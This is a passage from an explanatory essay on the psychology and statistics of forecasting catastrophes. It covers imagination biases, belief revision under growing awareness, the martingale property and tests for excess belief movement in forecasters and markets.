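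Yao and colleagues also tested how much the wording of questions about the past matters. When they asked Americans for events that had shaped America as a nation, 66% of the answers were positive, compared with 28% when they asked for public events from the past year and from ten or more years ago. Wording may matter just as much for questions about the future, but they didn't test that.

Separate lists could look gloomier for at least two reasons. One is that "excited" is a strong word, since someone can expect the economy to grow without being excited about it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yamashiro and colleagues asked for "positive" and "negative" events and still found a large gap. The other reason is that separate lists show how many worries people can produce when asked, while an open list shows what they mention unprompted. Someone who could name ten worries and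 five hopes might mention only the three most important of each in an open list, which would then look balanced.

The question format does not explain all the findings either. Yao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mert, Hou and Wang, who also asked open questions and found that Americans and Turks were pessimistic about their countries while Chinese participants were not. The evidence from open questions is therefore mixed for Americans.

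The Chinese results are more consistent. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to imagine either their own future or China's. Each person described one event in the next week, one in the next year and one in 10 to 15 years, then rated its emotional tone from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For the most distant events, ratings among 226 students in Beijing averaged 5.67 for the country's future and 5.36 for personal futures. Among 220 other adults, the averages were 5.79 and 5.74. Neither sample showed a significant difference between the personal and national futures.

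Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong national identity, satisfaction with how the country is doing and positive news coverage all contribute to the positive answers, but acknowledge that social pressure and self-censorship may have made the answers more positive. They collected the data in 2020. Because they asked for only one event per period, their results show the tone of what people imagined, not how easily it came to mind. Still, together with the lists from Yao and colleagues, these results make it unlikely that people everywhere find a bad national future easier to imagine.

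If news coverage shapes what people imagine, forecasters who spend their days reading about a particular danger may picture it most easily. They may also know the most about it, so it is hard to tell whether a high estimate from them reflects their knowledge or how easily they can imagine the danger.

Some of the pessimism may be accurate. Scatolon, Galdi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality*, found in two studies with 600 Italians that people expected wealth inequality to grow, which roughly matched the actual trend, although they underestimated its current level. A list of worries can also reflect what people already believe. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 59% of Americans said their country's best years were behind it and 40% said they were ahead. Smith, Cooperman and Deane report that the split was much closer when Pew asked about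 optimism directly, with 51% pessimistic and 48% optimistic about the country's future. People may think of worries quickly because they already expect things to go badly, rather than becoming pessimistic because worries come to mind quickly.

### Whether ease raises the probability

The best evidence linking the two claims comes from research on gains and losses. *Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) reports five experiments in which people tended to judge losses more likely than gains. Losses attracted more attention, so people were more inclined to imagine them, which seemed to explain why they judged losses more likely. The effect carried over to how likely people thought they were to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where judging the loss more likely is an error.

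A loss in a gamble is very different from a societal catastrophe, however, and people may overestimate bad outcomes for reasons unrelated to imagination. *Estimating the probability of negative events* describes an experiment in which people saw an objective display of an event's probability. They judged an event that someone could control to be more likely when its consequences were extremely bad. One possible reason is that people prefer to err on the safe side. A homeowner would rather waste some money on sandbags than risk losing the house by underestimating the chance of a flood. If severity has this effect by itself, people could overestimate a terrible outcome even when they struggle to picture it.

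The evidence about countries is less direct. Scatolon and colleagues cite research on economic risks in which people were too pessimistic about how many families in their country would face economic problems, but too optimistic about their own risk. Shrikanth and colleagues found the same split in lists of hopes and worries. But different people took part in the two lines of research, so we can't tell whether those who thought of worries most easily also gave the highest estimates.

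Yamashiro and colleagues did compare lists with attitudes in the same people. Those who listed a larger share of positive events in their country's future felt more hopeful about it, with a correlation of 0.33 in 2020 and 0.47 in 2022. But feeling hopeful is different from judging a good outcome probable, and people who already feel hopeful may think of good events more easily. The researchers also warned that their task can't show whether people expect the events they list or think of them for other reasons. For example, someone who has seen a film about an asteroid impact can describe one in detail without expecting it to happen.

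A study of young Israelis came closer to measuring both things at once. In *Young generations' hopelessness perpetuates long-term conflicts*, Hasler, Leshem and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality to give 81 people in their twenties the body of either an 80-year-old or someone their own age. The participants then described possible future events in their society and rated how probable they were. People who described positive events in more words also tended to rate them as more probable, but the correlation was only 0.25. With a statistical method that makes fewer assumptions, it was 0.21 and no longer significant. The number of words is also a poor measure of ease, since someone may write more about an event because they have thought about it for years. The correlation also concerns positive events, and the virtual bodies made no significant difference to how people described or rated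 negative ones.

People can imagine a future without thinking it likely. In *What could be?*, a study of how people imagine alternative societies, one group of participants described futures they found undesirable but rated them neither likely nor unlikely. Another group described futures they thought were both desirable and possible.

In a direct test, researchers would ask people to imagine a societal disaster and an improvement of similar size, measure how easily they imagined each, and then ask how probable each was. No known study has done this. Yamashiro and colleagues listed the relationship between ease and likelihood as an important question for future work. For now, the claim that ease of imagining inflates estimates of societal catastrophe depends on combining experiments on elections, diseases and gambles with experiments on lists of worries. The inference is plausible, but it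 could be wrong if people judge societal disasters in some other way, such as by looking up how often they have happened.

### Why disasters make easier stories

Catastrophe may be easier to imagine partly because stories need conflict, and a disaster supplies plenty, such as a bad decision, an ignored warning or a failed safeguard. A good outcome is often just the absence of a disaster. A decade without nuclear war is hard to turn into a story because most of what keeps the peace is routine. When people do tell stories about peace, they tend to choose near misses. In one of the best known, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in September 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, but that story is still mostly about how a war could have started.

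Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that descriptions of ideal societies tend to sound dull because nobody has serious problems, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because so much of ordinary life is missing. Readers also disagree about how they would like to live, while nearly all of them agree that a pandemic that kills a billion people would be terrible. A writer can therefore describe a disaster in detail and readers will still agree that it is one, but each detail added to a utopia may put somebody off.

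A future can be unpleasant to read about and still be good to live in, so these difficulties are not evidence that such a future is unlikely. But they could affect estimates if forecasters judge likelihood by how convincing a story is.

How much this would distort the probability of catastrophe depends on what the forecaster sees as the alternatives. Suppose someone gives catastrophe 5%, an ideal society 10%, and all the futures in between 85%. If the ideal society is so hard to picture that the forecaster halves its weight to 5 and rescales the rest, the probability of catastrophe becomes

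5 / (5 + 5 + 85) = 5.3%

This is hardly a change. If the forecaster instead halves the weight of the futures in between, because nothing in them makes a good story, the result is

5 / (5 + 10 + 42.5) = 8.7%

The difficulty of describing utopia matters much more to a forecaster who expects either catastrophe or utopia. If someone gives catastrophe 20% and utopia 80%, halving utopia's weight to 40 raises the probability of catastrophe to 20/60, or 33%.

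It is unclear whether people give ordinary futures too little weight. They don't need a story to believe that next year will be much like this one, and Wack complained that forecasters assume this too often. The lack of a story probably does most harm when a forecaster spends a week building a disaster scenario and only then tries to think of alternatives. Writers can reduce the problem by putting the same effort into the alternatives. AI 2027, for example, has one ending in which AI destroys humanity and one in which people keep control of it.

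### When people neglect bad outcomes

People often disregard bad scenarios about their own plans. In a study published in 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to predict when they would finish a task. Some first wrote a pessimistic scenario, with or without an optimistic one. This did not change their predictions, and they rated pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than optimistic ones. In further experiments, people disregarded pessimistic scenarios about their own work even when the researchers had made them plausible, but they considered such scenarios when predicting someone else's completion time.

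This is an exception to the finding that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. The participants wrote the scenarios themselves and still did not change their predictions. The researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, meaning that people found reasons to dismiss a conclusion they didn't want. The same could happen with larger risks. An engineer who runs a dam may write a scenario in which it fails and then explain why that couldn't happen, while an outside inspector who writes the same scenario may raise their estimate of the risk of failure. A group assessing its own project might therefore be less likely than outsiders to overestimate the risks, but more likely to ignore real dangers.

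Adam Mastroianni and Ethan Ludwin-Peery found another kind of optimism in *Things Could Be Better* (2022). When they asked people how various things could be different, people mostly described improvements. The pattern persisted across different wordings of the question and among Chinese people who answered in Mandarin. In one of the eight studies, people found it easier to come up with ways things could be worse, but still tended to imagine improvements when left to choose.

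What people find easy to imagine can therefore differ from what they imagine unprompted. This may help explain why lists of future events sometimes look less gloomy when people can list anything than when they list hopes and worries separately. The comparison has limits, because someone who says that a phone could have a longer battery life isn't predicting that it will. But it suggests that forecasters who can choose their subject won't necessarily choose a disaster. Most forecasters of catastrophe don't have that choice, because someone has asked them about the disaster.

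Disasters without precedent are another exception, as the flood-plain managers in Kates's study showed. In the economists' memory model, people judge the probability of a new risk to be close to zero if they remember nothing similar enough to it, however large the real risk is.

The lists that Yamashiro and colleagues collected in spring 2020 show how much a real event can change what people imagine. The 912 participants mentioned the coronavirus or the pandemic directly at least 950 times. Without matching lists from 2019, nobody can say how many of them would have mentioned a pandemic a year earlier, but surely far fewer would have, even though the danger already existed.

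Fiction can partly make up for a lack of experience, so many people can picture a nuclear war or an asteroid impact without having lived through one. However, films and novels tend to depict sudden, visible disasters, so a gradual collapse of several harvests may remain hard to picture. A forecaster who imagines a pandemic as it appears in a film may overestimate the chance of that course of events and overlook a slower one that would kill more people.

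Forecasters can also underestimate how quickly a development will come, even one they can picture and often think about, as many did with AI progress.

### Personal, national and global outcomes

In ordinary times, people seem to imagine good outcomes for themselves more easily than bad ones. The students in Szpunar and Schacter's study also found negative events in their own future slightly less plausible at first. A crisis such as the pandemic can cancel this optimism, and Bilgin's results suggest that the optimism doesn't extend to losses in a gamble. A forecaster whose own plans are at stake is more likely to underestimate the probability of a bad outcome than to overestimate it.

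When people in North America and the European countries studied think about their country's future, they imagine bad events more easily than good ones, at least when they list the two separately. This imbalance is weaker or absent in some studies that use open questions, and it does not appear in China. It probably affects forecasts of wars, recessions or political collapse the most, because these events are both national and familiar.

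Hardly anyone has studied how easily people imagine global outcomes. Polls measure what people believe, not how easily they can imagine it. According to the Post Carbon Institute, roughly half of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 surveyed in ten countries thought humanity was doomed. The survey was about climate change, which most respondents had heard about since childhood, so it doesn't show how they would judge a catastrophe that nobody had described to them.

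A global disaster that people have often seen in films or the news is probably easier to imagine than the many uneventful ways of avoiding it. A disaster with no precedent or familiar image is more likely to be overlooked until someone writes a scenario about it. If the forecaster in the opening example wrote about a nuclear war between two familiar rivals, much of the rise from 5% to 12% may be due to how easily such stories come to mind. But if the scenario described a danger the forecaster had never considered, the original 5% probably didn't include it, and some increase was justified.

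## When building a scenario is a good reason to change a forecast

Writing a scenario can reveal a danger to a forecaster who has received no new information. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that both of a dam's drainage pumps fail in a major flood. Each pump fails in 10% of such floods, so the forecaster multiplies the two figures and gets 1%. While writing a scenario about a flood, they consider what happens if the storm brings down the local power line, which it does in 5% of major floods, and remember that both pumps run off that line. The chance that both fail is therefore at least 5%. The forecaster already knew all of these facts but had never put them together, and should now raise the estimate.

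### Learning by thinking

In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo explains that people know many facts without having drawn the conclusions that follow. Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain lot bans parking on Wednesdays, and still drive there to park. People don't have enough time and memory to work out every consequence of a fact as soon as they learn it, so they do it when the need arises, such as when they write a scenario.

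Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how a hidden coin landed has empirical uncertainty, and has to look at the coin to resolve it. Thinking alone can reduce logical uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, because the digit can be calculated. Forecasts of catastrophe usually involve both kinds.

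Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In formal logic, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of every digit of π. By this standard, the dam forecaster's 1% was incoherent from the start, and the forecaster corrected it by thinking.

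Garrabrant and colleagues devised a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, no trading strategy a computer can work out quickly should make unlimited profits at limited risk by trading at those prices. The researchers call the method "ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources inefficiently.

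One of the principles behind it is useful in ordinary forecasting, though. A reasoner who can't calculate a distant digit of π should give it a 10% chance of being a 7, because about a tenth of such claims are true. An engineer who has found a hidden weakness in 4 of the last 20 dams should, before examining the next dam, give it a 20% chance of having one. That estimate already accounts for part of what a scenario might reveal, and should fall if a thorough search finds nothing.

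Lombrozo warns that conclusions people reach by thinking may be false. People tend to favour explanations with few root causes, often without noticing. A forecaster may therefore find a story convincing mainly because a single decision sets off everything else. Trying to explain something can also expose gaps. People overestimate how well they understand a zipper until they try to explain how it works, and a forecaster may find that they can't explain how the second step of a war would lead to the third. In that case, writing the scenario is a reason to lower the estimate.

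### Possibilities the forecaster had never considered

Sometimes a scenario introduces a possibility the forecaster had not considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for discovering a continent he had never heard of. Ordinary Bayesian revision can't handle such discoveries, because it only moves probability among possibilities that already have some.

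The economists Karni and Vierø propose that the probability of a new possibility should come from all the old ones in proportion, so that their ratios stay the same. For example, a forecaster gives war 2%, a pandemic 3% and no catastrophe 95%. The forecaster then thinks of solar storms for the first time and gives a catastrophic one 4%. The old figures shrink to 1.92%, 2.88% and 91.2%, and the total for catastrophe rises from 5% to 8.8%. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism, because ordinary revision eliminates possibilities and shares their probability among the rest in proportion.

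The rule doesn't specify how the forecaster should arrive at the 4%. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require even keeping the ratios fixed, because a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones. If a solar storm could blind early-warning satellites, a forecaster who thinks of solar storms should raise the probability of war relative to that of a pandemic. Schipper (2025) shows that people who are even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may switch to a different set when they become aware of a new event. A forecaster who has overlooked an obvious danger has some reason to doubt the rest of the list.

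*Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that people did not systematically depart from the rule when the changed world still contained parts of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, people eventually replaced their whole view.

Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow. Someone wondering which film the cinema is showing may have considered only thrillers and comedies, then realise that it could be a drama, which adds a possibility. They may also realise that the film's foreign dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which only divides the possibilities they already had.

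Whether a new danger should raise the total depends on what the original 5% covered. If the forecaster only added up the dangers they could name, the total should rise. But if the 5% included 3% for named dangers and 2% for anything else, a new danger with a probability of 1% can come out of the 2%, and the total stays at 5%.

People probably set aside too little probability for events they haven't thought of. An earlier version of the study by Becker and colleagues, also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, reported that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen it. The people shown incomplete fault trees likewise added too little to "all other problems". A forecaster who finds a new danger should therefore usually raise the total probability of catastrophe somewhat, even if they had already set some aside for unknown dangers.

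### How much a convincing path should count

After a week of writing, the forecaster may be able to say, "I wrote a path to catastrophe that I cannot fault." Bayes' rule makes it possible to work out how much this is worth as evidence. The forecaster has to estimate how likely they were to end up with such a path if the catastrophe is coming, and how likely if it is not. If these chances are 95% and 80%, an estimate of 5% becomes

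0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 5.9%

Other pairs of figures give very different results:

| Chance of such a path if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 30% | 13.6% |

To justify a move from 5% to 12%, the forecaster must have been about 2.6 times as likely to find a convincing path if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Only this ratio matters, however high or low the two chances are.

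The ratio will often be much lower than that, because a route to disaster can exist without events following it. Cold War analysts described many believable paths to a nuclear war that never happened. The first row of the table describes a writer skilled enough to make almost anything plausible, so they learn almost nothing from succeeding.

Forecasters can roughly estimate the second figure by writing paths to disasters that could have happened in the past decade but did not. If they find no fault in eight out of ten paths, the figure is around 80%. The true figure may be higher, since knowing that a disaster never happened probably makes it easier to find faults in the path.

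A path that has survived a colleague's criticism is also stronger evidence than one that only its author has checked. Lombrozo describes a study in which people evaluated arguments without knowing that they had made some of them earlier in the experiment. They correctly rejected their own invalid arguments about two thirds of the time.

Failing to build a scenario should also change the forecast. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of writing a convincing path to a catastrophe that will happen, and a 30% chance for one that won't, then trying for a week and failing should lower a 5% forecast to about 0.7%. A forecaster who would have stayed at 5% after failing has no good reason to raise the forecast after succeeding.

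A forecaster who has found something specific can often skip this test and recalculate. The dam forecaster doesn't need to ask how convincing the flood story was, because the shared power line shows that 1% was too low.

### Supposing something and learning it

A scenario writer supposes that the first event has happened and works out what would follow. According to Bayesian theory, a person who supposes a border clash should give war the same probability as they would after learning that a clash had occurred. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people's judgments follow this rule.

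In each of two experiments, 40 Princeton students looked through decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, then drew a card face down. Half the students saw part of the card, such as the dog, and estimated the chance that the square was green. The others saw none of the card and estimated the same chance supposing that it showed a dog. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates on average, but those who had seen part of the card were more accurate. They missed the true probability by an average of 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, compared with 16 and 21 for those who only supposed.

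A third experiment, with 60 students, was closer to forecasting. The students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or in some rounds lost, a swing state in the 1992 election. One group first watched the experimenter look up the same result in another state, a second group only supposed that result, and a control group considered no other state.

| Group | Average estimate | Average Brier score |
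|---|---|---|
| Learned the other result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the other result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

Students' expectations for one state changed when they learned the result in another, but hardly changed when they only supposed it. The students who supposed a result had a Brier score no better than if they had answered 50% every time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these students may have been unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed the result.

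These groups had only 20 students each, but *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found a similar effect among 450 people. A computer picked one of two bags and drew a coloured ball from it, and participants estimated the chance that it had picked each bag. Those who saw the colour were off from the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who considered one hypothetical colour were off by 4 points more and reacted less to the evidence.

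A third group considered both possible colours side by side and missed by 2.4 points more than those who saw the ball. Comparing the colours removed the extra error only when the two were equally informative. Before the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether considering both colours in advance would affect accuracy. Only one expected it to make people less accurate.

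These results are consistent with the finding that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. In the experiments behind that finding, people judged the same outcome they had imagined, while in these they supposed one fact and judged another. A scenario writer does both, so they may underestimate how much a border clash would raise the chance of war and also overestimate the chance of war because they have been picturing it.

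Breaking the estimate into parts helps to separate the two errors. Say the forecaster gives a clash a 10% chance, and war a 32% chance if there is a clash and 2% if there is not. The overall chance of war is

0.10 × 0.32 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5%

After a week of writing about the clash, the forecaster says 12%. If the 32% and the 2% have not changed, their estimate of the chance of a clash must have risen from 10% to about 33%. A forecaster who has learned nothing that makes a clash more likely has treated imagining a clash as evidence that one will happen.

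Writing the scenario may instead have changed the 32%. Perhaps the forecaster now realises that if a clash happened, they would put the chance of war at 60%. The total should then rise to 7.8%, and the increase corrects an earlier failure to take the supposition seriously enough. Neither group of researchers tested whether a detailed scenario helps people in this way.

### Who studies disasters and what they look for

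Specialists may give high estimates because of what they have learned, but they may also have been worried before they started studying the subject. Imagine 1,000 graduates, of whom 100 give a catastrophe a 20% chance and 900 give it 2%. If 20 of the worried graduates and 9 of the others decide to study it, the new specialists' average estimate is 14% before any of them has learned anything or changed their mind, compared with 3.8% for all the graduates.

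In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) saw signs of such selection in a tournament where superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. Participants estimated the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of such a disaster at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. The danger from AI should have little to do with the danger from asteroids, so Clancy concluded that general pessimism or optimism was affecting the estimates.

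Clancy thinks specialists are more likely to be too pessimistic than superforecasters are to be too optimistic. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes might well choose to study them, but there is no obvious reason why someone who is too optimistic about them would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also find out when their forecasts fail, while specialists don't necessarily get that feedback.

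The correlation could have other causes. Someone who thinks modern societies are fragile will expect more deaths from almost any shock, including an eruption, and may be right. Some people may also give higher figures for any very small probability, as in the survey about COVID-19 and red hair. Either would link the two estimates, so the correlation alone doesn't show that specialists exaggerate the danger they study.

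Specialists may also know of dangers that others have missed, which would partly explain their higher estimates. Clancy accepts that they may start with this advantage, but points out that the two groups gave these forecasts after exchanging arguments. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer, because a virologist may have a sense of what a laboratory can do that is hard to convey in an online discussion, and may not want to describe a dangerous method to strangers.

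Selection can also affect which arguments readers see. Researchers looking for ways a pandemic could start will probably find some, while fewer people may be looking for reasons it won't. A reader who sees ten routes to disaster and two reasons for reassurance has mostly learned how researchers divided their effort. If a dam's owner pays for the safety study, the imbalance could instead favor reassurance. In both cases, readers should ask how many such arguments the same search would have produced if the danger were small.

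Facts that others can check are less vulnerable to this problem. If both pumps run off one power line, it doesn't matter whether a pessimist or an optimist noticed. But a one-sided search can still mislead by leaving facts out. Someone looking only for ways the dam could fail might never mention that it also has a spillway that works without electricity.

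## Statistical tests for biased revision

Outsiders can rarely check what a forecaster noticed while writing a scenario, or how one-sided the search was. They can more easily get a record of the forecaster's probabilities over time, and economists and psychologists have devised several ways to test such records for bias. Most of these methods start from the rule that a rational forecaster's revisions should average zero.

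### Why revisions should average zero

Suppose a nuclear arms treaty comes up for renewal next year. A forecaster gives it a 20% chance of lapsing, and puts the probability of a nuclear war by 2040 at 17% if it lapses and 2% if it doesn't. The law of total probability, which adds up the different ways an event can come about, gives the overall probability of war:

0.20 × 0.17 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 5%

Next year the forecaster will know what happened to the treaty and will hold one of the two estimates, 17% or 2%. Weighted by their chances, they average 5%, which is today's estimate. The same is true of anything else the forecaster might learn. If E₁, E₂ and so on are all the possible findings, and exactly one of them will turn out to be true, then

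P(war) = P(E₁) × P(war | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(war | E₂) + …

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule will move to P(war | E₁) on learning E₁, so the right-hand side is the probability they expect, on average, to hold later. The equality of the two sides is called the martingale property.

The forecaster can still predict the direction of the next revision. In the treaty example, the estimate has an 80% chance of falling by 3 points and a 20% chance of rising by 12 points.

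The rule also limits how far an estimate is likely to rise. A forecaster at 5% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a 10% chance of 50% already averages to 5%, even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. In general, an estimate of p has at most a 1/x chance of ever reaching x times p. The chance of going from 5% to 12% is therefore at most 42%, so a forecaster who says "5%, but I will probably be at 12% once I have written the scenario" is contradicting themselves.

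Falls in probability are much less restricted than rises. A forecaster at 5% can be up to 97% sure of dropping to 2.5% or lower. People who think a disaster is unlikely can therefore expect to become less worried, but not much more worried.

### Expecting to become more worried

Joe Carlsmith, who used a six-premise argument to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, applied this rule to himself in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a better model came out. That makes sense if the progress surprised them, but someone who expects the progress, and expects to be alarmed by it, should already be alarmed.

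In an example Carlsmith wrote before GPT-6 existed, someone gives it an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, so their estimate today should be 42%. But someone who has never seen such a system may not be able to imagine their reaction to it. They may guess that they would say 20% instead of 50%, which would lower today's estimate to 18%.

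This person could lose money. They would agree now to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly capable. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, but they will actually value it at $50.

Carlsmith thought he had made a similar mistake. He had given the relevant kind of AI a 65% chance of being built by 2070, so his 5% estimate for catastrophe implied a risk of only about 8% once it existed. On reflection, he expected that machines outperforming people at science and strategy would frighten him more than that. In the experiments, people reacted less to a fact they were asked to suppose than to one they learned, which suggests that this mistake may be common.

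This reasoning only works for people who trust their later judgement. Carlsmith mentions someone with a fear of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to raise their estimate before boarding. Suppose a forecaster expects a week of writing scenarios to take them from 5% to 12%. The martingale property shows that the two figures conflict but not which is wrong, so the forecaster has to decide whether the week will be more like meeting GPT-6 or more like boarding the plane. If scenarios usually uncover real dangers, the estimate should already be higher than 5%, but if they mostly make a danger vivid, the forecaster should distrust the 12%.

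Carlsmith also warned against sticking to an old estimate just to be consistent. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it. By the rule, he should have thought beforehand that such an increase was less than 50% likely. He could not say whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and he acknowledged that the 5% may have been a mistake.

### When steady movement is rational

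When someone's estimate rises slowly for years, other people sometimes urge them to jump straight to where it seems to be heading. The online essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that this can be bad advice. Its example is a catastrophe that will happen unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. Every month without a solution makes the catastrophe slightly more likely, but finding one would make it much less likely.

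Suppose a catastrophe will happen in ten years unless someone finds a solution, and the chance of finding one is about 26% each year. The probability of catastrophe is then 5% at the start. If no solution appears, it rises to 6.7% after one year, 9.1% after two and 12.3% after three. A forecaster who made only these upward revisions would have been correct each time. At the start, there was a 59% chance that someone would find a solution within three years and the estimate would drop to zero, and a 41% chance that it would reach 12.3%, which gives an average estimate of 5%.

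Carlsmith describes a similar case from the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell them so. They therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, in which case they should raise their estimate to 10%. This increase is predictable even though they will probably survive, but it is only two percentage points. Anyone who panics and jumps to 50% when they see no sign has broken the rule.

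A reader commenting on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a reason why a steady rise in an estimate may even need to be reversed. A forecaster might hear one person after another say they have come to believe in a danger, and raise the estimate a little each time. If all of these people are relying on the same original finding, the forecaster has counted it many times. The forecaster should then lower the estimate, and jumping to the end of the trend would make the error worse.

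### Measuring excess movement

A forecaster who learns something important should end up more certain, on average, than before. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to something other than evidence. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin made this idea precise in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) by comparing two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

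The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the forecaster revises p by an amount d. The movement is d², and the fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − (p + d)(1 − p − d) = d² − d(1 − 2p)

Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement leaves the excess movement:

excess = d(1 − 2p)

By the martingale property, d averages zero whatever p is, so the excess does too.

When an outcome is unlikely, as in forecasts of catastrophe, the test mostly measures upward or downward drift in the estimate. The factor 1 − 2p in the formula is 0.9 at 5%, so the excess nearly equals the revision. Over many revisions of a low probability, the excess adds up to roughly the estimate's total rise. At 50% the factor is zero, so a revision from there adds nothing to the excess.

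Take a forecaster who goes from 5% to 15%, back to 5%, up to 15% again and then to 10%:

| Revision | d | 1 − 2p | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | +0.10 | 0.9 | +0.090 |
| 15% to 5% | −0.10 | 0.7 | −0.070 |
| 5% to 15% | +0.10 | 0.9 | +0.090 |
| 15% to 10% | −0.05 | 0.7 | −0.035 |
| Total | +0.05 | | +0.075 |

A single revision from 5% to 10% would have produced an excess of 0.045. The back-and-forth swings account for the other 0.030, so more than half of the excess comes from the net rise of five percentage points.

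An excess of 0.075 doesn't prove that this forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecaster's excess only has to average zero over many cases. A single record can be strong evidence of irrationality only if it contains a huge amount of movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.95. Each ten-point swing adds 0.01, so reaching 0.95 would take 95 of them. The path in the table has a total movement of 0.0325.

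No single record can show that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Say the politician has a 50% chance of getting through the last 100 days without one. In the half of such campaigns with no gaffe, a rational observer's estimate of the chance of a win climbs from 50% to 100% by less than a percentage point a day, with a total movement of about 0.003.

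The same relationship gives a rough idea of how often a forecaster should revise. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, another online essay, calculates that someone who always moves by one point up or down needs an average of 2,500 moves to get from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and 475 if they start at 5%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, those 475 moves would amount to about one revision a week. But commenters pointed out that evidence may arrive unevenly. If the only evidence about a disaster is whether it has happened yet, the forecaster will lower their estimate very slightly each week and perhaps raise it enormously once. We therefore can't tell whether forecasters revise too often without some idea of how large their revisions should be.

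### What real forecasters and markets do

In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of probabilities. The first came from 3,408 volunteers in the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project took part in. The second came from FanGraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. The third came from bets placed during matches on the British exchange Betfair.

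| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement as a share of the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | 291 | 120% |
| FanGraphs algorithm | 11,753 | 93% |
| Betfair prices | 286,257 | 105% |

The tournament forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Random reporting errors also create excess movement, but they would need a standard deviation of about 13 points around a belief of 50% to explain the whole result, a size that Augenblick and Rabin thought implausibly large. The excess also seems to be partly a personal trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

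The Betfair market came closer to the rule, and its figure fell to 101% when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small bets. Errors can cancel out in an average, though. In one case they found, movement and uncertainty nearly balanced over whole events even though people overreacted early and underreacted later. A forecasting system can also fail the test without any psychology, as the FanGraphs algorithm does. It looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, so a fact may affect its forecast at one moment and not at the next.

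Members of the public may do much worse than tournament volunteers. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn and found that movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain this.

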